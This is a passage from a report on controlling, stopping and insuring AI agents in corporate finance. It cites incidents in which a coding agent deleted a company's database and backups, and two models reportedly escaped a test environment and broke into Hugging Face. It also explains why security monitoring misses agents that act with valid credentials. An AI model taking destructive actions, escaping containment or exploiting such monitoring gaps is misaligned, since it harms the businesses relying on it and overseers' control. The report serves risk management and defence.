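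Auditors can do much of the work without becoming AI specialists. Serine suggests asking whether a reviewer had enough context to challenge the agent, and whether the escalation procedure worked under time pressure. Any competent auditor could also find that the manufacturer's agent uses an account that can release $50,000. Deciding whether two models are independent enough to check each other is harder, and an audit department may need to hire a specialist for that.

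## Stopping an agent, recovering and paying for the loss

Audits usually find failures weeks or months after they happen. When an agent is still doing damage, somebody has to notice, stop it, repair what it changed, find the cause, tell the right people and work out who pays for the loss.

### Why minutes matter

Suppose a company much larger than the manufacturer has an agent that makes 50 payments a minute. Two per cent of them go to the wrong account, at $1,000 each. After *t* minutes, the agent has misdirected:

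50 × 0.02 × $1,000 × t = $1,000 × t

If the company stops the agent after five minutes, the agent will have misdirected $5,000. After four hours, the total will be $240,000. Most respondents in the Cloud Security Alliance's survey needed five hours or longer, which would cost this company at least $300,000.

Those minutes include the time to notice the problem, decide what to do and make the agent stop. An alarm that goes off within a minute is of little use if the employee on duty needs permission from a manager who cannot be reached.

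The loss can also grow faster than the formula suggests. In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), the engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata warns that an agent can make one wrong decision and then base further actions on it. The payments agent might see that a supplier is still unpaid and pay the same wrong account again.

### Why intrusion alerts can miss an agent

Most security alerts respond to signs of an intruder, such as malware, repeated failed logins, or an account opening files it has never used. The payments agent shows none of these signs because it logs in from its usual server with a valid credential and uses the same payment function thousands of times a day. The security log records which account used which function, but not whether the company owed the money. An article in Security Magazine makes a similar point about PocketOS, whose coding agent did not hack anything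 because it already had access.

Some security tools learn an account's usual activity and flag departures from it. This works better for a clerk than for an agent, which may do different things every day and speed up whenever there is a backlog. Alerts are more useful when they come from running the auditor's checks for duplicates and unconfirmed accounts while the agent is working. Finance staff can judge these alerts quickly, so they should receive them as well as the security team.

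### What 150 incidents show about detection

*Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) analyses 150 incidents in systems that combine at least two AI components, such as a search tool and a model that writes answers from the results. The incidents include 97 from the public records of open-source projects and 53 from unnamed companies.

In 51 per cent of the incidents, the system kept producing wrong output while passing every health check. These silent failures took 4.2 days on average to detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. Ordinary IT monitoring checks whether a system is running and whether it returns errors, but most AI failures return the web's standard code for success.

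| Time until the payments agent stops | Money misdirected |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | $5,000 |
| 12 minutes (average to detect a crash) | $12,000 |
| 4 hours | $240,000 |
| 4.2 days (average to detect a silent failure) | About $6 million |

At one company, a scheduled job changed the model that indexed documents but not the matching model that processed users' questions. The search tool began returning irrelevant documents, and the system wrote fluent answers from them for nine days, until a user complained. Paul and Nandy recorded how each incident was discovered but did not publish the totals, so this case doesn't show that users usually find such failures first.

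The 4.2-day figure may well be too low, because the study only includes incidents with a documented cause and so leaves out silent failures that nobody has found. But it could also be too high for agents that take actions. Many of the systems studied only answered questions, and a supplier who hasn't been paid may complain sooner than a reader who got a poor answer. The 53 company incidents also come from a small number of organisations. At least one anecdote cannot be right as printed. The failure supposedly happened because a computer treated 0.85 and 0.85000000000000001 as different numbers, but the standard number format in both programming languages involved stores them as the same number. The gap between minutes and days is too large for errors like this to explain, but the exact averages are less reliable.

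### Stopping the agent

Shutting down the agent's program may not stop everything it has started. Payments may already be in a queue at the bank, and other agents may be working on its instructions. Cancelling its credential is more thorough, because every action that depends on the credential should then fail. But some systems accept a cancelled token until it expires. If the agent uses a clerk's account, cancelling the credential also locks out the clerk.

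Stopping an agent abruptly can cause errors. If the agent is stopped after it sends a payment but before it records it, it may pay again when it restarts. The usual remedy is to give each payment a unique reference and have the payment system refuse a second payment with the same reference.

A company can rehearse a stop to find out how long it takes. ISACA's European poll found that most organisations could not say how quickly they could shut down an AI system. If a drill takes the larger company ten minutes, it knows that an agent could make $10,000 of wrong payments even if the alarm is immediate.

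Staff also need a way to carry on without the agent, or they will hesitate to stop it. At three minutes each, the manufacturer's 900 daily invoices would take 45 hours to process by hand, a day's work for about six clerks. The company may no longer employ that many, so it should decide in advance which suppliers to pay first.

### Limits that work at machine speed

A spending cap stops payments when their total reaches a limit, without waiting for a person. Suppose the larger company's agent normally pays out $3 million an hour and the company caps hourly payments at $3.6 million. If a fault makes the agent pay every invoice twice, it reaches the cap after 36 minutes, when $1.8 million of the payments are duplicates. If 2 per cent of payments go to the wrong account, the hourly total stays normal, so the cap doesn't stop them.

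Narrower caps work better. A limit of $10,000 an hour on payments to recently added accounts would stop many frauds without delaying payments to regular suppliers. A company can also cap what it spends on running the agent. In one incident Paul and Nandy describe, a system kept retrying a failed request over a weekend and ran up $2,400 in charges. A cap of $100 a day would have kept the bill to about $200.

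A circuit breaker automatically cuts off a component when its errors reach a threshold. Paul and Nandy set theirs at five failures in 30 seconds. The payments agent makes one wrong payment a minute, so it would rarely trip this breaker even if the system detected every mistake. The system may also count all of these payments as successes. A company therefore has to choose errors that the system can detect and a threshold that suits them. The manufacturer's payment system normally blocks about ten attempts a month to pay unconfirmed accounts. Three blocked attempts in one hour would almost never happen by chance, so the system could pause the agent at that point.

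Delayed deletion hides a record at once but erases it only later. Railway's 48-hour delay would be long enough for a live database, because customers notice within minutes when one disappears, but too short for a silent failure that takes 4.2 days to find. The manufacturer might not notice that one supplier's payment history is missing until the month-end reconciliation, so it would need a delay of more than a month for those records.

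The best measurements of such limits come from a six-component test system that Paul and Nandy built. They caused 23 kinds of fault in it, one for each type of failure in their incident list, and ran each fault 100 times with and without each safeguard.

| Safeguard | What they measured | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | Components that a fault reached | 3.8 | 0.4 |
| Separate resources for each component | Share of requests affected | 78% | 28% |
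| Three or more safeguards together | Average time to recover | 28.7 minutes | 8.4 minutes |

Quality checks between components also caught 73 per cent of the silent faults before they reached users. These effects are large, but Paul and Nandy chose both the faults and the safeguards, and compared the combined safeguards only with basic monitoring. They acknowledge that many companies already do more than basic monitoring. Their experiments did not include spending caps or delayed deletion, and none took place in a live business.

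### What a company can and cannot undo

| Harm | What the company can do | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted or overwritten records | Restore them from a backup | Work done since the backup |
| A payment to the wrong account | Ask the bank to recall it or the recipient to return it | The whole amount, if a fraudster has moved it |
| Disclosed passwords | Replace them | Anything an attacker did in the meantime |
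| Disclosed personal data | Warn the people affected | The disclosure itself |
| A wrong promise to a customer | Correct it before the customer relies on it | A duty to honour it or pay compensation |

A faster response limits all of these, but a backup helps only with the first. For payments and disclosures, a check before the action protects a company more than any recovery plan.

Even deleted records can be hard to restore. PocketOS lost its recent backups because they were in the volume that its agent deleted, so a company should keep copies that the agent's credentials cannot reach. Backups can also expire before anyone notices the loss. Suppose the manufacturer keeps nightly backups for seven days and its agent wipes a supplier's payment history. If staff find out nine days later, every remaining backup will be missing that history.

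An older monthly copy would still have the history, but restoring the whole database from it would discard the records of thousands of correctly paid invoices. A log of every change, with the old and new values, is better because staff can use it to reverse only the agent's merger. They would then have to check any payments made under the merged record, because correcting the record doesn't return the money.

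### A lost television series

In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of the second season of the reality series *The Challenge Sverige*. It wrote that the production company, Mastiff, had "let an AI agent into the server". Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) repeated the newspaper's claim that nobody could restore the project and that hundreds of days of work were gone.

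The broadcaster, TV4, denies that AI was involved. Priestley (2026) reports in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* that TV4 investigated and concluded that human error had caused the deletion. TV4 confirms that a backup failed and that editors have to cut the series again from the surviving raw footage, which moves the premiere from November into 2027.

TV4 was investigating its own programme, but its findings are better evidence than the first report, so the case counts as a backup failure and not a confirmed agent failure. The backup was an ineffective control no matter who deleted the edit. A test restore might have revealed the fault while the original still existed. The footage survived, so the loss was recoverable, but only by redoing the editing.

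### Finding the cause and reporting it

The Swedish case also shows why a company should establish the cause before blaming an agent. Staff should copy the logs and the agent's settings before restarting or updating anything, because a restart can erase the evidence. *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* (2026), an article by the law firm Morgan Lewis, advises companies to preserve such records because an insurer may also need them to decide whether a policy covers the loss.

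A company has to make some reports before it knows exactly what went wrong. If the agent has paid a fraudster, the company should call the bank at once. Insurance policies usually require prompt notice, so a company that spends two months investigating first may weaken its claim. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the accidental loss or disclosure of personal data can be a breach that the company must report, even if no attacker was involved. A company that logs the incident only as an IT fault could miss that duty.

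### Who answers for what an agent does

A company cannot easily avoid liability by blaming its software. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could claim the discount within 90 days of buying his ticket, even if he had already travelled. But a page it linked to ruled out claims made after travel, and the airline refused his claim.

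In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

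The decision is a modest precedent for agents because it came from a small claims tribunal and concerned a statement, not an action. The lawyer Barry Sookman, writing in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), regrets that the decision contains little about why the airline was negligent. He also cites an older US case closer to an agent's work, in which a court held an insurer to a policy renewal made by its computer, reasoning that a computer follows only its programmers' directions. That reasoning fits an agent less well because nobody writes an agent's steps in advance, but the company still chooses to give the agent its tools.

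A German court extended the principle to generative AI in June 2026. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the Regional Court of Munich held Google directly liable for AI summaries that falsely linked two publishers to scams. Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources, but the court treated the summaries as Google's own statements. Like Moffatt's case, this ruling concerned what a system told people, not a payment or deletion by an agent.

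Official guidance covers actions more directly. Britain's competition and consumer regulator, the CMA, tells businesses in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that they are as responsible for an agent as for an employee, even if another company supplied the agent. If the agent wrongly refuses refunds, for example, the business must correct it quickly. Breaches of consumer law can bring fines of up to 10 per cent of worldwide turnover.

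In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts, published a statement on how the law of England and Wales treats non-deliberate harm from AI. The statement starts from the position that an AI system cannot itself be liable because it has no legal personality, according to the law firm Freshfields. The panel concluded that existing law can generally deal with non-deliberate harm from AI. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that the panel thinks a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without people. The statement is not binding, as Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) notes.

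A customer might therefore recover part of a loss from an agent's supplier or developer, but the contract may limit the amount. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) reports that suppliers' standard terms typically cap liability at 12 months of fees and offer no performance warranty. If the manufacturer pays $30,000 a year for its agent, this cap would limit its claim to $30,000 even if the agent misdirected $240,000.

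### Which insurance covers a failure with no attacker

The 12-month cap is one finding of *Smart Systems, Blind Spots* (Hill and Pocock, March 2026), a paper by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re with MIT and Testudo, which sells AI insurance. The paper compares AI risks with four common kinds of insurance policy and finds significant gaps in each. The table applies its findings, and those of Morgan Lewis, to the manufacturer's agent. Actual cover depends on each policy's wording.

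| Policy | What it usually covers | If the agent makes a mistake with no attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Data breaches, ransomware and some outages | May cover a resulting breach or outage, but probably not a wrong payment |
| Technology errors and omissions | Claims against companies that supply technology | Could fund the supplier's compensation to the manufacturer |
| Crime | Theft and fraud | Unlikely to apply if nobody stole anything |
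| Commercial general liability | Injury, property damage and advertising harm to others | Unlikely to cover a purely financial loss |
| Product liability | Harm from a product, such as a self-driving vehicle | Unlikely to cover a purely financial loss |

Cyber insurance is the type of cover most likely to be misunderstood. Many policies require a "security failure" or "unauthorized access", but the manufacturer authorised its agent. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays* (2026), an opinion article, uses PocketOS as an example of a loss with no attacker and "possibly no trigger". Morgan Lewis notes that a cyber policy may still cover a recognised event such as a network interruption, so the lack of an attacker does not always rule out cover. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, finds that non-malicious claims, including those from human error and flawed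 software, are becoming more significant.

A company attacked by somebody else's agent should have a stronger insurance claim than one harmed by its own, since it never gave the agent access. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Still, Insurance Business' *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage* notes that the victim's cover depends on how its policy defines the event.

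New exclusions have reduced some of the remaining cover. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, a US body that drafts standard policy wording and is unrelated to the standards organisation ISO, introduced a generative AI exclusion for commercial general liability. *The End of 'Silent AI'*, an analysis by the law firm Fenwick, says the exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury arising from generative AI. Each insurer decides whether to use it. The exclusion could matter a great deal to a company whose agent controls machinery, but it would make little difference to one whose agent misdirects a payment, because this type of policy was unlikely to cover that loss anyway.

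Some insurers have gone further and added "absolute" exclusions to policies that protect directors and officers, ruling out any claim arising from the use of AI. If the manufacturer's shareholders sued its directors over losses from the agent, such an exclusion could leave the directors without cover. Fenwick warns that insurers may also narrow cover by revising definitions, so a policy can lose AI cover without any clause titled "AI exclusion".

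Other insurers are adding cover. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions and found a public position for 461 of the combinations. Of these positions, 53 per cent were offers of cover, 27 per cent were unclear and 20 per cent were exclusions. The study counted a risk as covered if an insurer's marketing named it, so the 53 per cent is an upper limit and doesn't predict how many claims insurers would pay. None of the products expressly covered employees' unapproved AI tools, and several excluded them, so an unlisted agent may be uninsured as well as unmonitored.

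Specialist AI policies also differ in whose losses they cover. Liability insurance pays what a company owes to others, such as a customer its agent misled. It wouldn't normally replace money the company's own agent sent to the wrong account. Testudo's product, for example, focuses on defending companies against lawsuits. Munich Re instead insures performance guarantees, so an agent's supplier could promise a maximum error rate and use the insurance to compensate customers if the agent exceeded it. That would suit the manufacturer better, provided it could prove the error rate.

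Hill and Pocock's evidence of demand for AI insurance is weaker than their comparison of policies. They report that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978 per cent between 2021 and 2025, but patent, copyright and privacy-related injury claims made up a third of the cases. The growth is therefore weak evidence about agents that delete data or misdirect money. Gallagher Re and Testudo would also benefit if companies bought more AI insurance.

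Insurers have little claims history to base prices on. Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, suggests that they start with what an agent is authorized to do, which systems it can change and which actions need approval. On that basis, the manufacturer might pay less for cover if its payment system enforced the $5,000 limit. But a policy with a high overall limit may still pay little for AI losses. Infosecurity Magazine gives the example of a $5 million cyber policy that covers only $500,000 of AI claims.

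Some policies also exclude failures that affect many customers at once, such as a faulty update to a widely used model. The manufacturer should ask its insurers in writing whether they would pay if its own agent, using valid credentials and with no attacker involved, sent $240,000 to the wrong accounts. If the answer is no, the risk register should show that the manufacturer would bear this loss itself.
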